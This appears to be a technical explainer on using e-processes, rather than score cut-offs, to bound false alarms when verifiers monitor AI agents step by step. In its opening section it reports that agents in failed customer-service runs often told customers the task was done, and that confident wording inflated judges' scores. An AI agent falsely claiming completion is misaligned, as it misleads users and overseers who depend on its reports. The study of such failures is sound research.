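# Statistical guarantees for verifier-based decisions about AI agents: e-processes compared with score thresholds

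## Agents, verifiers and the two errors a monitor can make

An AI agent is a system that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database, running code or writing the next step of a calculation. Agents make mistakes, and often nobody can tell that a run has failed until it is over. Developers therefore add a second model, called a verifier, to score the agent's work after every step, and a monitor that raises an alarm when the scores look bad. The scores alone don't guarantee a limit on how often these alarms are wrong. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) provides one by turning the scores into a running measure of evidence called an e-process. The main alternative is simpler. It keeps the verifier's own score and uses past runs to choose a cut-off with a proven bound on its error rate.

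A user's prompt $o_0$ starts the run. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$, such as the output of a tool. The trajectory up to step $t$ is $H_t = (o_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$. The verifier reads $H_t$ and returns a score $S_t$, usually between 0 and 1, where a low score suggests that the run is going wrong. The run ends after $T$ steps, and $T$ varies by task, so the number of scores is not known in advance. Each finished trajectory has a label, $Y = 1$ if the final output is correct (a successful trajectory) and $Y = 0$ if it is not.

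The label must come from a source other than the agent's own report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs on the benchmark tau2-bench, where a program compares the final state of a database with what the task required. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent had told the customer that the job was done. A hidden test suite can supply the label for coding tasks, and an answer key can supply it for mathematics. However, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) noted that an answer key also passes solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Human labels are noisy too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), graduate students labeled 931 runs of phone-operating agents as successes or failures, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on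 average before they discussed their differences. A monitor's error rates are measured against labels like these.

### Two common verifiers

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess the trajectory. In their experiments on tool-using agents, Sadhuka and colleagues used Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from Anthropic. After each tool call, they gave it the problem, the calls so far with their arguments, and the maximum number of calls allowed, and asked for the probability of success as a number between 0 and 1. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead asked six judges of coding agents to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the run was to fail in the end.

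Either way, the score is generated text and tends to be coarse. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard judges gave both trajectories the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark. When the score was instead an average of 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, the correct trajectory scored higher in 77.5% of pairs, up from 73.1%.

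A process reward model is a language model with special training in scoring steps. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, about 800,000 marks in all, and trained a model to predict whether a step is correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without the human marks. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and measured it by having another model finish the solution eight times from that point. If at least one of the eight attempts reached the right answer, the step counted as good. Sadhuka and colleagues used the resulting model to score the step-by-step reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4. The approach also extends beyond mathematics: in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, a 2026 paper on data-analysis agents, one step comprises the agent's reasoning,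 its action and the result. (An outcome reward model, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines it, scores only a complete response, which is too late for a monitor that has to act during the run.)

A score can be useful without being a probability of success. Under the Math-Shepherd rule, a step from which one attempt in eight succeeds gets the same training label as a step from which all eight do, so a high score need not mean that the trajectory will probably succeed.

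Verifier accuracy also varies. Wang, Gu and colleagues tried six judging methods with five underlying LLMs on the runs of phone-operating agents, and agreement with the human labels ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. When they examined the hardest cases with two of those LLMs, one mostly rejected good runs and the other mostly accepted bad ones. Training a better verifier would help, but as Sadhuka and colleagues point out, it requires access to the model's weights and a correctness label for every step, and it still doesn't provide an error rate for the decision. Their method treats the verifier as a black box, using only its scores.

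### What the alarm is for

An alarm is useful only if it leads to action. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) mentions halting the run, calling in a stronger verifier and asking a person to review the work.

Halting can save a lot of computation because failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, as *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) notes for coding agents. *BAGEN* (2026) stopped a run whenever the model itself predicted that it could not finish the task. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on failed runs, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports up to 60.2% fewer generated tokens while keeping 90% of the successes. Its monitor reads the agent's internal activations, so it needs more than black-box access.

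Whether such a trade is worth making depends on a balance that Liang and colleagues worked out. Let $g$ be the share of the execution cost that stopping avoids, $m$ the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and $r$ the fraction of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. Total cost changes by the factor $1 - g + m$ and the number of solved tasks by the factor $1 - r$, so the cost per solved task changes by

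$$\frac{1 - g + m}{1 - r},$$

and stopping pays only if $g > m + r$. One of their judges, Claude Opus 5, watched Claude Sonnet 4.6 at work on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. It avoided 16.0% of the execution cost, added 44.9% in monitoring cost and stopped 4.3% of the successful runs. The ratio is 1.289/0.957, or about 1.35, so each solved task cost a third more than with no monitor at all. Most of that loss came from the price of the judge. With a cheap monitor $m$ almost vanishes and the comparison is between $g$ and $r$, so an operator who does not know $r$ cannot tell whether the monitor is saving money or losing it.

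When the alarm sends work to a person, that person's time is the scarce resource. Advani proposes this use for customer-service agents, where lightweight detectors would pick out the runs in which a claim of completion is probably false. A monitor can also withhold an output. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a gate decides on each round whether the system acts on a model's answer or abstains. Letting a bad answer through may well be the worse mistake in that setting.

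### The decision as a hypothesis test

After every step, the monitor either raises the alarm or lets the run continue. Sadhuka and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis test, which starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only when the data would be improbable if it were true. Their null hypothesis is that the trajectory will succeed. They assume that the score sequences of successful trajectories follow one probability distribution, $P_1$, and those of unsuccessful trajectories another, $P_0$. The scores within a sequence may depend on one another in any way. After step $t$, the monitor computes a number $M_t$ from $S_1, \ldots, S_t$. As soon as $M_t$ exceeds a threshold, the monitor rejects the null hypothesis and flags the trajectory. If the run ends first, the monitor does not reject the null hypothesis. If $P_1$ and $P_0$ were identical, no rule based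 on the scores could predict the outcome better than guessing.

Although the monitor is looking for failure, its null hypothesis is success, because a test puts a firm bound on the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis and only then tries to make as many correct rejections as it can. The null hypothesis should therefore be the one whose wrongful rejection is most important to limit. If an alarm ends the run, a false alarm destroys a correct answer, whereas a missed failure leaves the operator roughly where they would have been without a monitor. Sadhuka and colleagues give a related reason, that bounding false alarms makes the alarms trustworthy. They leave the choice to the user, since the same techniques work with the hypotheses swapped. Swapping them seems more natural for a gate on dangerous outputs.

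Suppose that a monitor has watched 100 trajectories, with these invented results:

| | Flagged at some step | Never flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful ($Y = 1$) | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Unsuccessful ($Y = 0$) | 28 | 12 | 40 |

The **false alarm rate** is the probability that the monitor flags a successful trajectory at any step. In the table it is 6/60, or 10%. To control it at a level $\alpha$ chosen by the user means to guarantee

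$$P(\text{the monitor flags at some step } t \le T \mid Y = 1) \le \alpha.$$

The event covers the whole trajectory because one alarm is enough to end it: a successful run of 30 steps has to get through 30 checks. (Other names for the same error are "false kill", in *StopLoss*, and "false abort", in *BAGEN*.)

The **missed detection rate** is the probability that the monitor never flags an unsuccessful trajectory. Here it is 12/40, or 30%. **Power** is one minus the missed detection rate, or 70%. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false alarm rate of zero but also a power of zero, so a bound on false alarms means little without knowing the power.

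Each of these rates is a fraction of a row total, so a 10% false alarm rate does not mean that one alarm in ten is wrong. Of the 34 alarms in the table, 6 were wrong, or 18%. That share would change if the agent became better or worse at its tasks, even if the monitor's rates stayed the same.

**Detection delay** measures how late the correct alarms come. Schirmer and colleagues define it as the average fraction of the trajectory completed when the monitor flags a failure. If each of the 28 failures in the table would have run for 20 steps, and the alarms came at step 8 on average, the delay is 0.4. Sadhuka and colleagues count steps instead. Schirmer's measure covers only the failures that the monitor catches, so a monitor that catches a few obvious failures early and misses the rest will have a short delay. A monitor can also catch most failures but flag them too late to help much. In *PrefixGuard*,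 Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) set alarm thresholds for a nominal 10% false alarm rate. At those thresholds, two older monitoring methods caught between 81% and 100% of the failed runs on three of the paper's four benchmarks, but the alarms came just before the runs ended.

### Ranking quality and error rates

Researchers usually summarise a verifier's quality by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC). The AUC is the probability that the verifier gives a randomly chosen successful trajectory a better score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The verifiers in the e-valuator experiments had AUCs between 0.592 and 0.700, averaged over steps. Advani tried five judges with five prompts on tau2-bench, and even with the full task specification no combination exceeded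 an AUC of 0.65 at telling real successes from failures in which the agent claimed success. This was a hard test because these failures look the most like successes. Confident wording in the agent's messages raised the judges' scores by 0.27 to 0.36, whatever the true outcome.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not determine which scores fall below an alarm threshold. For example, suppose three successful trajectories score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and three unsuccessful ones score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The successful trajectory has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. A rule that flags every score below 0.55 catches two failures with no false alarms. If all six scores were 0.2 lower, the AUC would still be 0.78, but the same rule would flag two of the three successes.

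Liang and colleagues trained a small monitor on finished coding runs, fixed its threshold, and applied it to one agent on two benchmarks. The AUC, computed among moments at which runs had spent similar amounts, was 0.622 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.614 on a subset of the harder SWE-bench Pro. Yet the monitor stopped 1.0% of the successful runs on Verified (3 of 306) and 27.8% on Pro (40 of 144). They suggest two contributing causes: successful runs were longer on Pro (a median of 16 steps against 13), which gave the score more chances to cross the threshold, and the scores of successful runs may have shifted. Either change can occur without affecting the AUC. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) credits *PrefixGuard* with a similar earlier finding, that a strong ranking need not produce usable first alerts at low false alarm rates.

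Liang and colleagues had chosen the threshold to stop at most 5% of 90 successful runs from a third collection of coding tasks. Those 90 runs are a calibration set, a collection of past trajectories with known scores and labels that is used to fit a monitor or set its threshold. For a bound on false alarms, the successful trajectories in the set matter most, because they show how bad the scores of a good run can get. Sadhuka and colleagues found a few hundred labelled trajectories sufficient in their experiments, where they drew them at random from the same dataset as the test runs. The 90 runs in *StopLoss* came from different tasks than its test runs, and Liang and colleagues say that their 5% is a target on the calibration runs, with no guarantee when conditions change.

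During a new run, the monitor has scores but no label. The scores may come from a judge that ranks little better than chance, or from a reward model whose outputs were not designed to be probabilities of success. Can scores of unknown quality, together with a few hundred labelled examples, support a decision with a known error rate?

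## Why a cut-off on the verifier's score has no known error rate

The most obvious rule is to treat the score as the probability that the run will succeed. An operator who tolerates a false alarm rate of $\alpha$ then flags the run as soon as the score falls to $\alpha$ or below. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the monitor would flag only runs whose estimated chance of success has fallen to 10% or less. Sadhuka and colleagues used essentially this rule as a baseline, and its false alarm rate stayed below the target on some datasets and exceeded it on others.

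Even if the verifier's probabilities are exactly right, a cut-off on its score limits the share of alarms that are false, not the false alarm rate, which is the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm. Checking the score after every step gives a successful run more chances to trigger an alarm, so the false alarm rate of a single check understates the rate for the whole run.

### What a calibrated score controls

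A score is calibrated if every value equals the success rate of the cases that receive it, so that $P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s$. For example, 30% of the cases that score 0.3 succeed. A calibrated score can still be uninformative. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, a verifier that always returns 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless for raising alarms.

Suppose for now that the monitor looks only once, and flags the case if $S \le \alpha$. Each flagged case succeeds with a probability equal to its own score, which is at most $\alpha$, so the same limit holds for the flagged cases as a group:

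$$P(Y = 1 \mid \text{flag}) = E[S \mid S \le \alpha] \le \alpha.$$

This is the share of flagged cases that would have succeeded. The false alarm rate is the share of successful cases that the monitor flags. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$P(\text{flag} \mid Y = 1) = \frac{P(Y = 1 \mid \text{flag})\,P(\text{flag})}{P(Y = 1)} \le \alpha \cdot \frac{P(\text{flag})}{P(Y = 1)}.$$

So the bound depends on how often the monitor flags and how often the agent succeeds. Take $\alpha = 0.1$. If the agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and the monitor flags 20% of them, the false alarm rate is at most 3.3%, which is stricter than the operator asked for. If the agent succeeds on 5% and the monitor flags 80%, the formula gives 160%, which doesn't limit the false alarm rate because no rate can exceed 100%.

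Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which the rule fails badly. A calibrated score takes only two values, 0.005 in 99% of cases and 0.5 in the other 1%. The operator wants a false alarm rate of 1% and flags every score at or below 0.01. Out of 100,000 cases, 99,000 score 0.005, and 495 of those succeed. The remaining 1,000 score 0.5, and 500 of those succeed. The monitor flags 495 of the 995 successes, so its false alarm rate is about 50%. Yet only 0.5% of the flagged cases would have succeeded, as a calibrated score of 0.005 implies.

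An operator with one look and a calibrated score can repair this. The false alarm rate of any cut-off $c$ is $E[S \cdot \mathbf{1}\{S \le c\}]/E[S]$, where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{S \le c\}$ equals 1 for flagged cases and 0 otherwise, and the operator can estimate it from the scores alone, without any labels. A cruder fix is to lower the cut-off from $\alpha$ to $\alpha \cdot P(Y = 1)$, which brings the bound above down to at most $\alpha$. (In the two-value example, the only fixed cut-offs that meet the 1% target are those that never flag anything. The score is too coarse for anything better.)

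### Many looks at one trajectory

A monitor checks the verifier's score after every step of an agent's run. Suppose the operator has somehow found cut-offs that give each check a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. If the checks were independent, a successful run of ten steps would pass all of them with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. For a successful run of 30 steps, it would be 79%.

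In practice the looks are dependent, because the history that the verifier reads at each step contains everything it read at the step before. If each of ten looks flags 5% of successful runs, the share flagged at least once could be anywhere from 5%, if every look flags the same runs, to 50%, if every look flags different ones. The exact share depends on how the scores at different looks are related, which can change with the agent, the verifier and the tasks.

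Statisticians have long known this problem from clinical trials, where researchers are tempted to test the data as they come in. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten unadjusted tests raise a nominal 5% error rate to nearly 20% in one typical scenario. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives 14.2% for five equally spaced tests, 37.4% for 100 and 53.0% for 1,000. These rates are lower than they would be if the tests were independent, because each test reuses the earlier data. McPherson could calculate them because a standard statistical model describes how successive tests in a trial depend on one another, but nobody has such a model for an LLM judge's scores.

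#### Why p-values do not help

A p-value can replace the score at each step. If $k$ of $n$ successful past runs scored no higher than the current run at step $t$, the p-value is $p_t = (k+1)/(n+1)$. For a new successful run, the probability that $p_t \le \alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, whether or not the score is calibrated. A cut-off of $\alpha$ on the p-value therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ when it is applied at a single step.

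*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) points out that a p-value's guarantee applies to a sample size chosen in advance, and generally fails when the data determine when to stop. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates 200 tosses of a fair coin and tests for fairness at five points along the way, each at the 5% level. In 16.5% of 10,000 repetitions, the test wrongly declared the coin unfair at least once. A test based on an e-process did so in 3.1% of repetitions on the same kind of data.

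*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that, with unlimited data, someone who keeps checking a common p-value, such as that of the t-test, as data arrive will eventually reject a true null hypothesis with probability 1. Agent runs are too short for that, but the error rate starts to inflate early. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, found error rates more than twice the nominal level at 10,000 observations.

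The monitor also cannot combine the evidence by multiplying the p-values together. If two independent steps each have a p-value of 0.2, their product is 0.04, which looks significant, but two ideal p-values from a successful run have a product of 0.04 or less about 17% of the time.

#### What the Bonferroni correction costs

With at most $K$ looks, the Bonferroni correction sets the false alarm rate of each look to $\alpha/K$. The probability of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of these rates, $K \cdot \alpha/K = \alpha$, no matter how the scores depend on one another.

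The Bonferroni correction reduces power. To keep the total false alarm rate at 5% over ten looks, it allows each look only 0.5%. The James Lind Library reports that 1.07% per look was enough to keep the total at 5% in McPherson's scenario, so the Bonferroni threshold is about twice as strict as necessary. The excess strictness grows as the looks become more dependent on each other. If all ten tend to flag the same successful runs, the real false alarm rate is close to 0.5%, a tenth of the rate the operator accepted, and the monitor misses failures it could have caught.

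It also needs a lot of data. The smallest p-value that $n$ past runs can produce is $1/(n+1)$. To reach 0.5%, the operator needs at least 199 successful runs that got as far as the step in question. With a limit of 50 steps, each look may use 0.1%, which takes at least 999 such runs. With fewer, the monitor cannot raise an alarm at that step, however bad the score. This is hardest for long runs, because fewer past runs reach the late steps.

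Finally, Bonferroni requires a maximum number of steps. An operator without one can divide $\alpha$ unevenly, giving half to the first look, a quarter to the second and so on, since these shares never add up to more than $\alpha$. But with $\alpha = 5\%$, the tenth look would get only about 0.005%, and from there on the monitor could detect almost nothing.

### A score that keeps its meaning when the run stops

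Whether a good enough score could avoid the problem of repeated looks depends on what "calibrated" means for a sequence of scores. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, require calibration at each step separately, so that among the runs that reach step $t$ and score 0.3 there, 30% succeed. This is stricter than calibration over all steps pooled together, but it is still too weak for a monitor that stops at the first bad score.

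In a hypothetical set of 100 runs of ten steps each, 50 runs succeed. At every step, the verifier gives a score of 0.1 to ten runs: the same nine failures and a different success each time. It gives the other 90 runs, which include 49 successes, a score of 49/90, or about 0.54. The scores are perfectly calibrated at every step.

The monitor now flags any run whose score falls to 0.1. At step 1 it flags the nine failures and one run that would have succeeded. At each later step it flags one more run, always one that would have succeeded. By the end it has flagged 19 runs, each with a score of 0.1 when it was flagged, but 10 of them (53%) would have succeeded. The false alarm rate is 10/50, or 20%, although the rate at each single step is 2%.

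The history would have revealed the mistake. In this example, a run that scores 0.54 at step 1 and 0.1 at step 2 is certain to succeed, but the score at step 2 does not reflect that. What the monitor needs is the probability of success given everything so far,

$$S_t = P(Y = 1 \mid H_t).$$

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, sets this as the target for an agent's stated confidence. A score that meets it keeps its meaning whenever the monitor stops. To see why, group the flagged runs by their history up to the alarm. The decision to stop depended only on that history, so stopping gives no further information about the outcome, and the share of successes in the group is simply the score at that moment. Every such score is at most $\alpha$, so at most a share $\alpha$ of all flagged runs would have succeeded, no matter how many looks the monitor took. (For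 a black-box monitor, the probability of success given all the scores so far, $P(Y = 1 \mid S_1, \ldots, S_t)$, has the same property, provided that the monitor decides from the scores alone.)

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, prove the corresponding result for Bayesian tests. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and the data at the stopping point make one three times as likely as the other. Among all cases that stop with those odds, the favoured hypothesis is true three times as often as the other, whatever the stopping rule. This holds because each data sequence that ends with odds of $c$ is $c$ times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, and so is any collection of such sequences.

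The result depends on the probabilities being right. Hendriksen and colleagues warn that it has limited practical value when a researcher picks the prior probabilities for convenience and doesn't fully believe them. A monitor has the same weakness because the agent's overall success rate acts as the prior. A score that is exact on one set of tasks therefore becomes wrong when the tasks get harder.

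Even with this ideal score, a cut-off at $\alpha$ does not guarantee a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. Bayes' rule, applied to "flagged at any step" instead of "flagged", gives a bound of $\alpha / P(Y = 1)$. Lowering the cut-off to $\alpha \cdot P(Y = 1)$ keeps the total false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, now for any number of looks. Such a score is a likelihood ratio in another form, and the e-process also uses likelihood ratios.

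### How well calibrated verifiers are

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the cases into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{average score}_b - \text{success rate}_b\,\bigr|.$$

If half the cases score 0.9 and succeed 60% of the time, while the other half score 0.2 and succeed 20% of the time, the ECE is 0.15. The ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and it is zero for a verifier that always returns the average success rate.

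Process reward models tend to overestimate the chance of success. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested one of the better small ones, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on partial solutions by six language models. They compared its score with the probability of success given the history, which they estimated by having the same language model finish each partial solution many times. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on harder problems from the AIME competition. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the chance of success depends on which language model finishes the solution, and the reward model does not have that information. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, still describe these models as often poorly calibrated and too optimistic.

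*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes LLM judges as systematically overconfident, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined the problem in 14 models. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked eight small judges, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight kinds of task. The judges' average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.393. Stronger judges did better. The small judges had an average Brier score (the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome) of 0.414, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0.232, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. These judges scored single answers, whereas a judge of a half-finished trajectory also has to predict what the agent will do next.

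This kind of optimism makes alarms rarer, so an overconfident verifier can stay under the target false alarm rate while missing most failures. Checking the score repeatedly adds alarms. The two effects may cancel on one dataset but not on the next.

#### Isotonic recalibration

The operator can try to correct a miscalibrated score using labelled cases. Isotonic regression, a common method, replaces each score with an estimated success rate, under the single constraint that a higher score never gets a lower estimate. Suppose there were ten cases at each of the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and 1, 5, 3 and 8 of them succeeded, respectively. The success rates are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, so the middle two are in the wrong order. The method merges them into one group with 8 successes in 20, which makes the recalibrated scores 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Sadhuka and colleagues used this method for their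 second baseline, which flags a run when the recalibrated score falls below $\alpha$.

The map never reverses the order of two scores, so it can't make a verifier better at separating good runs from bad ones. It also takes only one score at a time. The scores in the example with 100 runs are already calibrated, so the map would change nothing and the false alarm rate would still be 20%.

Lin and colleagues found the same limitation in real runs. They had an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions that required looking up several facts, and after each step they asked it for the probability that its final answer would be correct. This is the agent's own estimate, and a separate verifier might behave differently. On average, the estimate was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Using one isotonic map for all steps reduced the pooled calibration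 error from 0.125 to 0.028, but the overconfidence at late steps hardly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly but was overconfident at every step.

In another of their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B worked on simulated household tasks, and its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.293, which is worse than guessing. The isotonic map could not reverse the order, so it gave almost every case the same value. This raised the AUC only to 0.498, no better than guessing, but the calibration error fell below 0.001, the lowest of the four estimators they compared.

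A map learned on one kind of task may also fail on another. Park and colleagues found that isotonic regression and other standard corrections typically did not work well on the AIME problems when fitted to easier ones. Afrin and Shihab moved isotonic maps between tasks 448 times. The Brier score improved on average, but in 33% of the transfers it was worse than with no correction. They fitted each map to only 24 answers, which is very few for such a flexible method. A simpler correction with one adjustable parameter did harm in 13% of transfers, and in 9% when they fitted it to 16 labelled answers from the new task.

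Training can bring a score closer to the probability of success given the history. Hathidara rewarded an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B for matching its stated confidence at each step to the final outcome, and the agent's expected calibration error (ECE) on simulated household tasks fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained harder. The operator of a black-box verifier cannot train it in this way.

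## How an e-process accumulates evidence

A threshold on the latest score works only if that score already reflects the whole history. An e-process instead combines the scores into a running product. The product starts at 1, and each new score multiplies it by a factor that increases or decreases it. The monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches a fixed level. The factors must be chosen so that, in successful runs, the product does not grow on average.

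### A fair bet against success

An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. For the monitor, the null hypothesis is that the run will succeed. Suppose the verifier's score is either low or high, and a step of a successful run gets a low score with probability 0.2. A rule that returns 2.5 for a low score and 0.625 for a high one gives an e-value, because its expected value under the null hypothesis is $0.2 \times 2.5 + 0.8 \times 0.625 = 1$.

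This can be read as a bet. A gambler who doubts that the run will succeed pays one dollar, and gets back $2.50 if the score is low and 62.5 cents if it is high. If the run is successful, those odds are fair and the gambler cannot expect to gain. A gambler who still makes a lot of money was either lucky or right to doubt. By Markov's inequality, a payoff of $20 or more has a probability of at most 5% under the null hypothesis, because a higher probability would raise the expected payoff above $1.

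Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, argued that researchers should report tests in betting terms because everyone understands the limitations of a bet. A p-value also has a betting interpretation. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a hundredfold payoff from the best bet in hindsight, rather than from a bet chosen before seeing the data. The same book traces the term "e-value" to a 2020 video call in which five researchers agreed on a single name to replace the different ones they had been using. The idea is much older, since the likelihood ratio of two fully specified hypotheses is an e-value.

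### From one bet to a running total

A run produces a series of scores, so the gambler keeps betting. Before each score, the gambler stakes all the money won so far on a new bet, which must be fair given the scores already seen. Let $M_t$ be the gambler's wealth after step $t$, with $M_0 = 1$, and write $\mathbb{E}_1$ for an expected value over successful runs. Fairness means that

$$\mathbb{E}_1[M_t \mid S_1, \ldots, S_{t-1}] = M_{t-1}.$$

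A non-negative process that starts at 1 and has this property is a test martingale. If the left side can also be smaller than the right, so that the bets are fair or worse, the process is a test supermartingale.

The gambler may also quit according to a stopping time $\tau$, which is a rule for deciding, from the scores so far, whether to stop. An e-process is a non-negative process that is an e-value at every stopping time, so $\mathbb{E}_1[M_\tau] \le 1$ whatever the rule. Every test martingale is an e-process. Quitting freezes the gambler's wealth, and every earlier bet was fair, so the choice of when to quit cannot raise the gambler's expected wealth above its starting value.

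Even if the number at each step is an e-value by itself, choosing when to stop based on the results so far can push the expected value above 1. Suppose two fair coins each pay 2 for heads and 0 for tails, so each payoff has an expected value of 1. Someone who keeps the first payoff if it is 2, and otherwise takes the second, expects $\frac{1}{2} \times 2 + \frac{1}{2} \times 1 = 1.5$. Scores calibrated only step by step have the same weakness. Reinvesting the first payoff in the second bet removes it, because a gambler who lost everything on the first coin has nothing to bet on the second.

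*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) connects this definition to strategic stopping. A drug company pays an upfront cost to run a trial, may end the trial whenever it likes, and then collects a reward that depends on the data. The paper shows that the reward divided by the upfront cost is an e-process if and only if no company with an ineffective drug can expect a profit under any stopping rule.

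### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville proved the result that turns an e-process into an alarm in his 1939 thesis, which was about the foundations of probability and had nothing to do with testing. If $M_t$ is an e-process, then

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at some step } t \mid Y = 1) \le \alpha.$$

For the proof, let the gambler quit at the first step where $M_t \ge 1/\alpha$, or at the end of the run if that never happens. Call this moment $\tau$. Then

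$$1 \ge \mathbb{E}_1[M_\tau] \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot P(\text{alarm} \mid Y = 1).$$

The first inequality is the definition of an e-process. The second holds because $M_\tau$ is at least $1/\alpha$ on every run with an alarm and at least 0 on all the others. Multiplying by $\alpha$ gives the result. (If runs can go on forever, the argument applies to the first $N$ steps for every $N$, and therefore to all steps together.)

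So an operator who wants a false alarm rate of at most 5% raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 20, and one who accepts 10% raises it at 10. The bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the operator doesn't need to divide $\alpha$ among the checks, as the Bonferroni correction does, or know in advance how long a run can last. They can check after every step, after every third step, or again after reading the transcript, because an alarm requires $M_t$ to have reached $1/\alpha$ at some step, and the bound covers all steps at once.

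The false alarm rate is usually somewhat below $\alpha$ because the two inequalities in the proof are rarely equalities, so a lower threshold could still keep the rate within $\alpha$. The more serious limitation is that the bound holds only if the bets are fair for successful runs, and making them fair requires knowing how the verifier scores those runs.

### The likelihood ratio of a score sequence

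Any series of fair bets satisfies Ville's inequality, including never betting at all. Koolen and Grünwald (2022), in *Log-optimal anytime-valid E-values*, point out that a process that always equals 1 is perfectly safe and rather useless. To catch failures, the bets must pay off on the scores that failing runs tend to get. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore use the likelihood ratio

$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}{p_1(S_1, \ldots, S_t)},$$

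where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities (or densities) of the scores so far on unsuccessful and successful runs.

Suppose that a step of an unsuccessful run gets a low score with probability 0.5, compared with 0.2 on a successful run, and that the scores within a run are independent once the outcome is fixed. A low score then multiplies the evidence by $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, and a high score multiplies it by $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. These are the payoffs of the bet described earlier. One run might go as follows:

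| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | low | low | high | low | low |
| Multiplier | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Evidence $M_t$ | 2.5 | 6.25 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.4 |

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the alarm triggers at step five, when the evidence passes 20. No single score could have triggered it, because even on successful runs, one in five scores is low. Two high scores roughly cancel one low score, since $2.5 \times 0.625^2 \approx 0.98$.

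#### Dependent scores

Real scores depend on one another, but the likelihood ratio is a test martingale all the same. To see this, split off the latest score:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} \cdot \frac{p_0(S_t \mid S_1, \ldots, S_{t-1})}{p_1(S_t \mid S_1, \ldots, S_{t-1})}.$$

On a successful run, the latest score follows $p_1$, so the expected value of the multiplier is

$$\int \frac{p_0(s \mid \text{past})}{p_1(s \mid \text{past})} \, p_1(s \mid \text{past}) \, ds = \int p_0(s \mid \text{past}) \, ds = 1.$$

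The $p_1$ terms cancel and leave the total probability of all possible scores under failure, which is 1. The argument uses conditional probabilities throughout and never assumes independence. (If some scores never occur on successful runs, the integral leaves them out and comes to less than 1. The process is then a supermartingale, and the bound still holds.)

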